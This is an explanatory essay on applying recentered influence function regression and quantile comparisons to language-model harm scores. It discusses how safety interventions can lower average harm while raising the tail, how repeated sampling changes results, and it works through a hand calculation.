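# Recentered influence functions for estimating how a safety intervention shifts the tail of harm scores

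## Harm scores, quantiles and why the tail needs its own measurement

A recentered influence function (RIF) makes it possible to study a quantile, such as the 95th percentile of a set of scores, with an ordinary regression. It gives each observation a number that measures its influence on the quantile, shifted so that the numbers average to the quantile. Regressing these numbers on explanatory variables estimates how the quantile moves when the makeup of the population changes slightly. Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux introduced the method in econometrics in *Unconditional Quantile Regressions* (2009), using the effect of union membership on wages as their example. They built it on the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that Frank Hampel developed in work of 1968 and 1974.

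In AI safety, the method could help measure how an intervention, such as further training on safe answers or a filter between the model and its users, changes a language model's worst outputs. Developers usually compare average scores from before and after such a change. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, observes that almost every benchmark of language-model safety or quality reports a mean. But an average can improve while the worst outputs stay the same or get worse. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that when people query a model billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviors will occur. A failure that occurs once in a million responses happens about a thousand times a day in a system that answers a billion queries daily.

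The simplest way to check how the intervention affects the worst outputs is to compute a high quantile of the harm scores with and without it, then subtract. RIF regression requires extra assumptions, so it is worth using only where it provides something this subtraction does not.

### Scores, quantiles and exceedance rates

A harm score is a number for how harmful one model output is, here from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful). The judge that assigns the score can be a classifier, another language model or a person. A classifier's score is often a probability, so a 0.9 may mean a high probability that the text is harmful rather than severe harm. Testers run the model on a fixed collection of prompts, called an evaluation suite, to measure the effect of an intervention, which is a change to training or deployment. Outputs are "treated" if they were produced with the intervention and "untreated"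 otherwise.

The table gives ten invented scores for each condition, in rising order.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Treated | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Write F(q) for the share of outputs that score q or less. The quantile q_τ is the smallest score at which F reaches τ, or in symbols q_τ = inf{q : F(q) ≥ τ}, which is the definition that Firpo and colleagues use. Nine of the ten untreated scores are 0.60 or less, so the untreated 90th percentile, q_0.9, is 0.60. The median, q_0.5, is 0.20. (Statistical software often interpolates between neighboring scores, which can change the answer noticeably with ten outputs and very little with several hundred.)

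The exceedance rate, 1 − F(q), is the share of outputs that score above a stated threshold q. Three of the ten untreated scores are above 0.4, so the exceedance rate at that threshold is 0.3. To get a quantile, one reads the same curve F in reverse, fixing a share and finding the corresponding score.

The density at a score is the slope of F there, or the share of outputs per unit of score. Seven untreated scores lie between 0 and 0.3, so the average density in that range is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Two lie between 0.5 and 1, so the average density there is 0.4. A quantile moves further where the density is lower. If an intervention pushes an extra 1 percent of outputs above a quantile, the quantile rises by roughly 0.01 divided by the density at that point, which is 0.004 at a density of 2.3 and 0.025 at a density of 0.4.

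In the treated row, the mean falls from 0.30 to 0.26, the median from 0.20 to 0.10, and the exceedance rate above 0.4 from 0.3 to 0.2, but the 90th percentile rises from 0.60 to 0.75. A developer who had only the mean, median and exceedance rate would call the intervention a success and miss the rise in the 90th percentile.

### What an average leaves open

The mean can stay within a limit while a share of prompts still gives unacceptable results. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) show this in *Beyond Average Safety* with a distribution that has only two values. Let μ be the limit on the mean, t a higher threshold that marks an unacceptable result, and α a share of prompts. Suppose the quantity of interest equals t + η on a share α of the prompts, where η is a small positive number, and 0 on the rest. Its mean is α(t + η). If αt < μ, a small enough η keeps the mean within the limit, while a share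 α of the prompts still lies above t.

Their quantity measures the loss of safety during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as the drop in a known safe response's log-probability from its value under the original model. The same arithmetic applies to harm scores as long as t + η does not exceed 1. Suppose a developer requires a mean harm score of at most 0.05 and regards any score above 0.8 as unacceptable. A model that scores 0.9 on 5 percent of prompts and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.045, so it meets the requirement on the mean even though 5 percent of its scores are unacceptable.

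A limit on the mean still restricts the tail. By Markov's inequality, the share of outputs at or above t cannot exceed the mean divided by t, so a mean of 0.05 allows at most 6.25 percent of outputs to score 0.8 or higher. The bound is strong only when the mean is very small. A mean of 0.3 allows up to a third of outputs to score 0.9 or more. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a fine-tuned Mistral model with mean toxicity around 0.3 and some highly toxic responses.

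The two-point construction proves that the mean and the tail can diverge, but it doesn't show how often they do. The way models are trained gives some reason to expect it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's ratings, typically maximizes average reward, and according to *Beyond Expectations* this leaves rare catastrophic outputs insufficiently controlled. Entesari and Fazlyab similarly criticize methods that try to preserve safety during fine-tuning by penalizing the average safety loss, because many easy examples can offset a few severe failures.

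Measurements across models are less dramatic. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) ran eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and had three language models judge the responses. They combined the judgments into an unbounded risk score for each prompt, then compared the models' mean risk with their expected shortfall, the average over the worst 5 percent of prompts. Gemini-1.5-Pro and Claude-3.5-Sonnet had nearly equal means (0.463 and 0.449), but their order reversed in the tail (3.50 and 3.78). Abhishek and colleagues take this as evidence that means understate tail exposure. However, the other nine models have the same rank on both measures, and the two that switch differ in expected shortfall by only about 8 percent. The paper also cautions that some models with neighboring ranks are statistically indistinguishable in the tail. The mean therefore ranked very different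 models nearly as well as expected shortfall did. Evaluating an intervention on a single model is harder, because the two versions may have similar scores and the training may have changed the shape of the distribution as well as its level.

### A safety alignment with a higher 90th percentile

Entesari and Fazlyab report such a case. They mainly study a new method for keeping a model safe while someone fine-tunes it on data that include harmful examples, but they also give scores for each model before and after an initial round of safety alignment, which is the intervention of interest here. This alignment was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with three passes over 5,000 prompt-and-response pairs labeled safe in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.

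For the evaluation, they held out 700 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and generated one 512-token response to each. They specify greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, for their tests of task accuracy, but they don't name a decoding rule for the harm responses. A moderation classifier, beaver-dam-7b, gave each response a probability for each of several categories of harm, and the highest probability is the harm score. Their main measure is the exceedance rate at 0.4, the cut-off from the original BeaverTails evaluation.

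Alignment cut the exceedance rate of Qwen-3.5-4B, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters, from 0.430 (301 prompts) to 0.350 (245 prompts). The percentiles of the harm score moved as follows.

| Percentile | Before alignment | After alignment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.161 | 0.094 | −0.067 |
| 25th | 0.248 | 0.164 | −0.084 |
| 50th | 0.365 | 0.296 | −0.069 |
| 75th | 0.531 | 0.504 | −0.027 |
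| 90th | 0.707 | 0.738 | +0.031 |
| 95th | 0.824 | 0.867 | +0.043 |
| 99th | 0.938 | 0.961 | +0.023 |

The two distributions cross somewhere between the 75th and 90th percentiles. The aligned model has lower scores below that point and higher scores above it. Entesari and Fazlyab don't report a mean harm score, but linear interpolation between the reported percentiles gives about 0.41 before alignment and 0.36 after, so the average very probably improved as well.

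What a developer would conclude from these data depends on the threshold. The exceedance rate at 0.4 fell by eight percentage points, or 56 of the 700 prompts. The rate at 0.707, the old 90th percentile, must have risen, since the new 90th percentile is higher. The same straight-line interpolation suggests that it rose from 10 percent to about 12 percent, or some 14 more prompts. A quantile comparison also doesn't show which prompts are responsible. The 70 highest-scoring prompts after alignment may not be the same 70 as before, and the table would look the same if alignment had made some formerly mild responses severe and some formerly severe responses mild.

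The crossing appears in this sample, but Entesari and Fazlyab report no standard errors for the two rows. Only 35 of the 700 prompts lie above the 95th percentile, and seven lie above the 99th. The published percentiles alone are not enough to determine whether a shift of 0.03 or 0.04 exceeds sampling error. The pattern also appears in models defended by AsFT, a technique that penalizes weight changes away from the direction of alignment. After fine-tuning on a sentiment task with half the data poisoned, these models averaged an exceedance rate of 0.371 and a 90th percentile of 0.774 over three seeds. The exceedance rate is again lower than the original model's, and the 90th percentile is higher. But these runs started from the same aligned model and used the same prompts, so they only weakly confirm the pattern.

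The crossing does not recur in the other models either. Entesari and Fazlyab repeated the alignment on Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate comparison, they aligned all three models with Antibody, a defense that uses a different training objective and twenty passes over the data instead of three. For Llama they report the median because its higher percentiles are all close to 1.

| Model and measure | Before alignment | Standard alignment | Antibody alignment |
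|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, share above 0.4 | 0.430 | 0.350 | 0.204 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, 90th percentile | 0.707 | 0.738 | 0.571 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, share above 0.4 | 0.434 | 0.546 | 0.224 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, 90th percentile | 0.715 | 0.781 | 0.582 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, share above 0.4 | 0.553 | 0.786 | 0.426 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, median | 0.435 | 0.781 | 0.351 |

Standard alignment worsened both the exceedance rate and the reported percentile on the 9B model and on Llama, and Antibody improved both on every model. In those comparisons, the exceedance rate alone would have shown which way the percentile moved. It would not have done so for the 4B model under standard alignment, and readers could not have known this from the exceedance rate.

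### RIF methods in AI evaluation

About a dozen searches of arXiv, PubMed and the web in December 2026 found no published RIF regression on AI evaluation scores. Such work is harder to search for because in machine learning "influence function" usually means an estimate of how a training example affects the trained model's behavior. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, uses the term this way. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) also uses the abbreviation RIF, for a modification that makes those estimates more accurate in models with very many parameters. In both uses, an influence function describes the rate at which a result changes when one data point gets slightly more weight. Machine-learning researchers apply it to training examples and the resulting model, while RIF regression applies it to scored outputs and a statistic of their scores.

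*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) is the most closely related AI study. It uses conditional quantile regression to estimate a high quantile of benchmark scores, around the 98th percentile, among models trained with a given amount of compute. Unconditional quantile regression concerns a quantile of all scores pooled together. The pooled scores are usually the relevant population for a safety team, because users encounter the full mix of a system's outputs.

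Researchers who study the tails of language-model scores have so far used other tools. Zhou surveys several, including rankings by expected shortfall and methods from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and rare events. Zhou's experiments also show that small samples can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise its tail index by 0.28. The tail index measures how slowly the probability of a score falls as scores become more extreme. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. A tail index is harder to estimate than a quantile, but the pilot had 100 responses above its 95th percentile, nearly three times as many as Entesari and Fazlyab had above theirs.

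Experience with RIF regression itself therefore comes from economics and public health. In a typical application, *From Coverage to Consequences* (2025) estimates how removing people from TennCare, Tennessee's public health insurance program, affected quantiles of a health outcome. Only one state made the change, and according to the study, available econometric tools do not give consistent standard errors for unconditional quantile estimates with a single treated cluster (a group of observations that share a source of variation). A safety team that compares one retrained model with its predecessor has a similar problem, because all the treated outputs come from one training run.

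## Choosing the distribution and the tail quantity to estimate

A language model usually generates text by random sampling, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Harm scores therefore vary both between prompts and between outputs for the same prompt. "The 95th percentile of the harm score" could refer to the scores of single outputs or to one summary score for each prompt, such as its average or worst score. A team has to choose between these before comparing quantiles, whether by subtraction or by RIF regression, because the choice determines what counts as one row of data.

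### Variation across prompts and within them

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two levels with the law of total variance. If Y is the score of an output and x is the prompt, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | x]) + E[Var(Y | x)].

The term Var(E[Y | x]) is the variance of the prompts' average scores, and E[Var(Y | x)] is the average variance in scores among repeated outputs to the same prompt. Wang measured both on math and coding tests, using the difference between two models' scores on the same question. The variance within questions was typically larger than the variance between them.

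Refusals of harmful requests vary in the same way, though on a minority of prompts. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature sets how random the sampling is). A judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts received more than one label. Changing the temperature explains some of this variation, but at a temperature of 1.0 the five seeds still gave conflicting labels on 13 to 24 percent of prompts. Labels conflicted on 5 to 12 percent of prompts even with greedy decoding, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding differences and inconsistency in the judge.

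The unstable prompts cluster by topic. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 20 answers to it share a label. 89 percent of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, and none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were.

### Three distributions of harm scores

Let F_x(y) be the share of outputs to prompt x that score y or less. A team can build three distributions from these curves.

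- The pooled distribution contains every output to every prompt. Its curve is the average of F_x(y) over prompts.
- The distribution of prompt averages contains one number for each prompt, the mean score of all the outputs that the model might give to it.
- The worst-in-k distribution also contains one number for each prompt, the highest score among k independent outputs. All k outputs score y or less with probability F_x(y)^k, so its curve is the average of F_x(y)^k over prompts.

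With k = 1, the worst-in-k distribution is the pooled distribution. If a model always gave the same output to the same prompt, all three distributions would be the same.

Two hypothetical models show how much they can differ. On every prompt, Model A has a 0.01 probability of giving a harmful output, which scores 1, and otherwise gives a harmless output, which scores 0. Model B always scores 1 on 1 percent of the prompts and always scores 0 on the rest.

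| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all outputs | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 99.5th percentile of all outputs | 1 | 1 |
| 99.5th percentile of prompt averages | 0.01 | 1 |
| Share of prompts with a score of 1 in 100 draws | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 95th percentile of worst-in-100 scores | 1 | 0 |

The pooled distributions are identical, with 99 percent zeros and 1 percent ones. Both have a total variance of 0.0099, but it lies entirely within prompts for model A and entirely between prompts for model B. Model B looks far worse by prompt averages, while model A does by worst-in-100 scores. One output per prompt is not enough to distinguish the two models, however many prompts the evaluation includes.

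Model A's result at k = 100 is as bad as it can be for its pooled distribution. The function p^k is convex for p between 0 and 1, so the average of F_x(y)^k is at least the pooled F(y)^k, with equality when every prompt has the same distribution of scores. For a given pooled distribution, repeated attempts therefore produce harmful outputs on the most prompts when the failures are spread evenly across prompts.

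The pooled distribution is the right one for questions about total traffic, such as how many harmful outputs users will receive in a week. If 100 users each send a different, randomly chosen prompt, the chance that at least one receives a harmful output is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent, for both models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this kind of probability the aggregate risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

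Prompt averages show whether the model fails routinely on particular requests. When the score is 0 or 1, a prompt's average is the chance that a sampled output shows the behavior in question, which Jones and colleagues call the prompt's elicitation probability. They define the behavior frequency as the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the behavior frequency is 0 for model A and 0.01 for model B. A developer could repair model B by finding and blocking its bad prompts, but this would not work for model A because it has no especially bad prompts.

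Worst-in-k scores apply when someone can try again. A user who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting a harmful output from model A and a 1 percent chance from model B. The same measure is useful for assessing reliability. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applies it to medical advice, where higher scores are better and the worst answer is the one with the lowest score. Each model answered 60 cases ten times. As k rose to 10, the expected worst score fell by about a third for MedGPT, a specialized medical model, and by two-thirds for Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B.

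A worst-in-k result is hard to interpret without knowing k, because changing k can change the result for the same model. For model A, the 95th percentile of the worst score is 0 up to k = 5 and 1 from k = 6 onward. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an AI agent's lowest score over the random seeds tested, and adding seeds can only lower that number. It also reports the mean of the worst fifth of runs and the share of runs that clear a threshold. Adding runs does not systematically raise or lower either of these.

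### How repeated sampling changes a safety evaluation

Angell and colleagues measured how much a worst-in-k result can differ from a test with one output per prompt. They used 313 harmful queries from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). Each of five models answered every query once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. The benchmark's judge scores outputs at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the researchers counted outputs scoring 0.75 or above as harmful. The table gives the share of queries with at least one harmful output.

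| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rises from five queries to about 230. A developer who saw only the greedy results would conclude that the model refuses nearly everything in the benchmark, and could not tell that most of the refusals can fail.

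The last column gives the percentage of queries that produced at least one harmful output, not the rate of harmful outputs. A query with a harm rate of one in 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one harmful output in 10,000 draws, and it then counts as much as a query that fails every time. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless outputs would have the same 63 percent chance of marking a perfectly safe query as harmful. The decoding method and the number of outputs both changed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. A single output at a temperature of 1.0 would be a cleaner baseline. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events, to estimate the low rates with fewer draws.

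The number of samples also changed the relative ranking of one pair of models. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per query. The other three models keep their ranks.

Other work finds larger reversals. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used the same set of about 90 prompts to compare a shallow test, with three outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0, with repeated sampling at temperatures up to 0.8. Models with similar shallow scores could have substantially different failure rates. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) applies the same method and describes a systematic re-ranking of models as the number of samples grows. These results are less directly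 about harm, because Broadwater counts as a failure every output that the judge does not label safe and coherent. That includes gibberish, which may become more common at higher temperatures.

The treated and untreated models therefore need the same number of draws and the same decoding settings. Those settings should also match deployment. If users will receive sampled outputs, a test with greedy decoding measures a different distribution from the one they will see.

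### Differences between quantiles and differences between prompts

Once a team has chosen a distribution, it can calculate the quantile effect by subtracting the untreated quantile from the treated one. This effect is the change in the quantile when the intervention goes from covering no outputs to covering all of them. A standard RIF regression instead estimates the share effect, which describes a small increase in the share of treated outputs. A quantile effect can differ from the change that the intervention made to the prompts at that quantile, as the table shows using invented average scores for ten prompts.

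| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Treated | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Change | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.90 |

Both rows contain the same ten numbers, so every quantile effect is zero, as are the changes in the mean and in every exceedance rate. Yet nine of the ten prompts got worse. The two medians are equal, but the median of the ten differences is 0.10. The mean of the differences, by contrast, always equals the difference between the means.

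*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) shows that the squared quantile effect, averaged over all quantiles, never exceeds the average squared change in the individual units. Here the first is 0 and the second is 0.09. On this measure, quantile effects can therefore understate, but not overstate, how much an intervention changed a model's behavior.

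They have the same distribution as the individual changes under rank invariance, the assumption that the treated score is a nondecreasing function of the untreated score, Y₁ = g(Y₀), so the intervention never reverses the order of two prompts. *A New Framework for Estimation of Unconditional Quantile Treatment Effects* (Borgen, Haupt and Wiborg, 2026) illustrates this with 100 people, where the person with the 31st highest outcome under treatment also has the 31st highest outcome without it. In the table above, rank invariance fails because prompt 10 moves from the highest rank to the lowest.

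Borgen, Haupt and Wiborg (2022), in *Quantile regression estimands and models*, explain that without rank invariance a quantile effect still compares the same quantile in the treated and untreated distributions, even if different units occupy it. For example, we can measure the rise in Qwen-3.5-4B's 90th percentile after safety alignment without assuming anything about ranks. Concluding that alignment raised the scores of the prompts that used to be at the 90th percentile would require rank invariance.

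In most fields, researchers cannot check whether a treatment preserves ranks. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so an experiment shows the distributions of outcomes with and without the drug, but never both outcomes for one person. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) therefore notes that the data do not determine the quantile of individual effects, and that rank invariance generally has no testable implications. *What's the Harm?* (2022) similarly notes that even experimental data can only bound the share of people whom a treatment harms. If the two rows of the table came from separate groups of prompts, they would be equally consistent with nine out of ten prompts getting worse and with no prompt changing.

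In an AI evaluation, unusually, a team can give the same prompt to the treated and untreated models as often as it likes. Wang points out that a language model, unlike a person, can answer a question again without remembering the previous attempt. The team can therefore directly estimate how each prompt's average harm score changes. It cannot do this in a live experiment that assigns each conversation to only one version of the model. Even with repeated prompts, a change in an individual output has no clear meaning, because nothing naturally matches the fifth treated output to a prompt with the fifth untreated one.

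Large offsetting changes do occur in practice, at least in tests of accuracy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between a language model and a compressed version that stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In 145 of them, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy. When every score is 0 or 1, equal accuracy means that every quantile is equal too. But in 128 of those 145 comparisons, the two versions differed on which questions they got right. The median disagreement across all 145 was 7.2 percent of questions. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, though Singh cautions that exact cancellation is more likely to happen by chance on such a small test.

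Some disagreement between two runs is sampling noise. If a team ran the invented model A twice on the same prompts, with no intervention, about 1 percent of prompts would appear to get worse and about 1 percent would appear to improve. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) accounted for this noise by drawing ten answers to each of 2,000 exam questions and counting only changes too large to be explained by the estimated measurement error. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, while 11.0 percent of questions reliably improved and 10.3 percent reliably deteriorated. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while 15.3 percent of questions reliably improved and 12.7 percent reliably deteriorated.

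The evidence of deterioration is stronger for Llama than for Qwen. Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random to see how many changes would appear by chance. For Llama, 270 questions deteriorated, which is above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results (229), but for Qwen, 254 deteriorated, which is below the 95th percentile (299). In the Llama comparison, scoring one greedy answer per question instead of ten draws showed no change on 42 percent of the questions that had reliably changed.

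Which kind of difference matters depends on the decision. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* argues that a policy maker who must give everyone the same treatment needs only the two overall distributions. A developer choosing which of two models to release is in that position, so the difference between quantiles is usually the relevant quantity. Prompt-by-prompt changes matter when particular requests have special status, for example because the developer has promised a regulator that a known failure will not return. They also help engineers find out what went wrong.

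### Settling the choices before scoring

The tail quantity should depend on the limit the team wants to enforce. If a particular score marks an unacceptable output, the exceedance rate at that score is the natural measure. If the team can tolerate a certain share of bad outputs, that share sets the quantile level, so a tolerance of one output in 100 corresponds to the 99th percentile. Expected shortfall is useful when the severity of scores beyond the quantile matters.

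A quantile can miss rare harmful outputs if its level is too low. Models A and B both have a pooled 95th percentile of 0 because only 1 percent of their outputs are harmful. When scores are only 0 or 1, the τ-quantile shows only whether the failure rate exceeds 1 − τ, so the exceedance rate is more informative.

The choice of tail quantity also depends on the scale of use. Jones and colleagues link the 99th percentile of elicitation probabilities to what one might expect among 100 queries, and the 99.99th percentile to 10,000 queries. Estimating such high percentiles calls for a very large suite or extrapolation with extreme value theory.

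The team must also decide whether its conclusion is about the prompts in the suite or a wider population of similar prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, makes this distinction for accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the larger set of similar questions they represent. Generalized accuracy has wider margins of error because they also account for which questions happened to be chosen, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. More draws per prompt can make an estimate for a fixed suite as precise as the team wants, but reducing the uncertainty about prompts outside the suite requires more prompts.

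That uncertainty can be large for harm scores. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and some estimated probabilities of a harmful output changed by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, one query's probability rose from about one in a million to 0.19 in the most harmful of its 25 rewordings. The maximum over 25 rewordings overstates the typical effect of rewording, but it shows that a request's score in one wording may be a poor guide to its score in another.

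The table suggests choices for four common decisions.

| Decision | Distribution | Tail quantity | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model to general users | All outputs pooled | Exceedance rate, or the quantile that matches the tolerated share of outputs | A sample that represents real use |
| Which kinds of request need a filter or more training | Prompt averages | Quantile that matches the tolerated share of requests | A wider population that covers many topics |
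| How many retries to allow | Worst in k, with k equal to the number of attempts allowed | Share of prompts with a score above the threshold | A wider population of requests from determined users |
| Whether known failures have returned | Changes in each prompt's average | Largest increases, and the share of prompts that got worse | The fixed suite of known failures |

The team should record its choice of distribution and tail quantity before anyone sees the scores, along with the judge, the decoding settings and the smallest change that would matter. Otherwise it can pick whichever result it prefers. With the Qwen-3.5-4B data, a developer could report the fall in the 75th percentile or the rise in the 90th, and either percentile would look like a reasonable measure of the tail. Researchers in the neighboring field of model compression rarely make this kind of advance commitment. Singh audited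 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

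## Computing a recentered influence function and running the regression

RIF regression replaces every harm score with one of two numbers, depending on whether the score is above the chosen quantile, then runs an ordinary regression on them. The table gives twenty invented scores from one model, few enough to do the calculation by hand. Ten are for single-turn prompts, where the user sends one message, and ten are for multi-turn prompts, where the harmful request ends a longer conversation. Suppose a team expects multi-turn use to grow and wants to know how this would change the 80th percentile of all scores.

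| Rank within group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Multi-turn | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Sixteen of the twenty scores are 0.52 or less, so q_0.8 is 0.52. One single-turn score and three multi-turn scores lie above it.

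### Adding a little weight at one value

To define Hampel's influence function exactly, let F be the distribution of scores, and let Δ_y be the distribution that puts all its weight on the value y. The mixture

F_ε = (1 − ε)F + εΔ_y

moves a share ε of the weight to y. For a statistic ν, such as the mean or a quantile, the influence function is the rate of change as ε rises from zero:

IF(y; ν) = lim_{ε→0} [ν(F_ε) − ν(F)] / ε.

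Rios-Avila (2020), in *Recentered influence functions (RIFs) in Stata*, compares computing an influence function to adding one person to an income survey and seeing how much the statistic changes.

The mean is the easiest case. The mean of the mixture is (1 − ε)μ + εy, which equals μ + ε(y − μ). The influence function is therefore y − μ, so scores further from the mean have more influence. The twenty scores have a mean of 0.328, so moving 1 percent of the weight to a score of 0.90 raises the mean by 0.01 × 0.572, or about 0.006.

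For a quantile, start with the share of the mixture that lies at or below a score q, which is (1 − ε)F(q) + ε1{y ≤ q}. The indicator 1{y ≤ q} equals 1 if y is at most q and 0 otherwise. The quantile of the mixture is the score at which this share equals τ. As ε changes, the quantile has to move so that the share stays at τ. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives

−F(q_τ) + 1{y ≤ q_τ} + f(q_τ) · dq/dε = 0,

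where f is the density of the scores. Since F(q_τ) = τ, the influence function is

IF(y; q_τ) = (τ − 1{y ≤ q_τ}) / f(q_τ).

The derivation needs a density that is continuous and above zero at the quantile.

This function takes only two values, τ/f(q_τ) for scores above the quantile and −(1 − τ)/f(q_τ) for scores at or below it. At the 95th percentile, adding weight above the quantile raises it 19 times as fast as adding the same weight below lowers it. How far a score lies above the quantile makes no difference. In the example, scores of 0.53 and 1 have the same influence on the 80th percentile. RIF regression for a quantile therefore cannot detect an intervention that only makes the worst outputs worse.

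### Adding the quantile back

The recentered influence function is the influence function plus the quantile itself:

RIF(y; q_τ) = q_τ + (τ − 1{y ≤ q_τ}) / f(q_τ).

Its average is the quantile. A share τ of scores has the lower value and a share 1 − τ has the higher one, so the average is

τ[q_τ − (1 − τ)/f(q_τ)] + (1 − τ)[q_τ + τ/f(q_τ)] = q_τ.

Adding the mean to its influence function gives μ + (y − μ) = y, so the RIF of the mean is the score itself, and an ordinary regression on scores is the RIF regression for the mean. Recentering changes only the intercept of a linear regression, as Rios-Avila points out, but it makes the fitted values average to the quantile.

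Firpo and colleagues also write the quantile RIF as c₁ · 1{y > q_τ} + c₂, with c₁ = 1/f(q_τ) and c₂ = q_τ − (1 − τ)/f(q_τ). The regression's outcome is therefore a scaled and shifted indicator for exceeding the quantile. Only the indicator varies across observations, so all the regression's information about the covariates comes from it.

### The calculation by hand

The procedure has four steps.

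1. Find the sample quantile of all the scores together.
2. Estimate the density of the scores at that point.
3. Give each output the higher RIF value if its score exceeds the quantile and the lower value otherwise.
4. Regress these values on the covariates.

The second step normally uses a kernel density estimate,

f̂(q) = (1/nb) Σ K((Y_i − q)/b),

where n is the number of outputs, K is a function that gives more weight to scores near q, and the bandwidth b sets how near they have to be. The simplest kernel counts the scores within b of the quantile and divides by 2bn. With b = 0.15, the window around 0.52 runs from 0.37 to 0.67 and holds five scores (0.38, 0.45, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60). The density estimate is 5/(20 × 0.30), or 0.833, and its reciprocal is 1.2.

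The lower RIF value is 0.52 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.28, and the higher one is 0.52 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.48. A harm score cannot be 1.48, but the RIF is not a score, and only its averages have a direct meaning.

| Group | Scores above 0.52 | Average RIF |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 1 of 10 | 0.9 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 1.48 = 0.40 |
| Multi-turn | 3 of 10 | 0.7 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 1.48 = 0.64 |
| All | 4 of 20 | 0.52 |

A linear regression on one yes-or-no covariate fits the two group averages exactly, so the intercept is 0.40 and the coefficient on multi-turn is 0.24. If the share of multi-turn prompts rose from 50 to 60 percent, the 80th percentile would rise by about 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024. The groups' own 80th percentiles are 0.33 and 0.60, which differ from the fitted values of 0.40 and 0.64.

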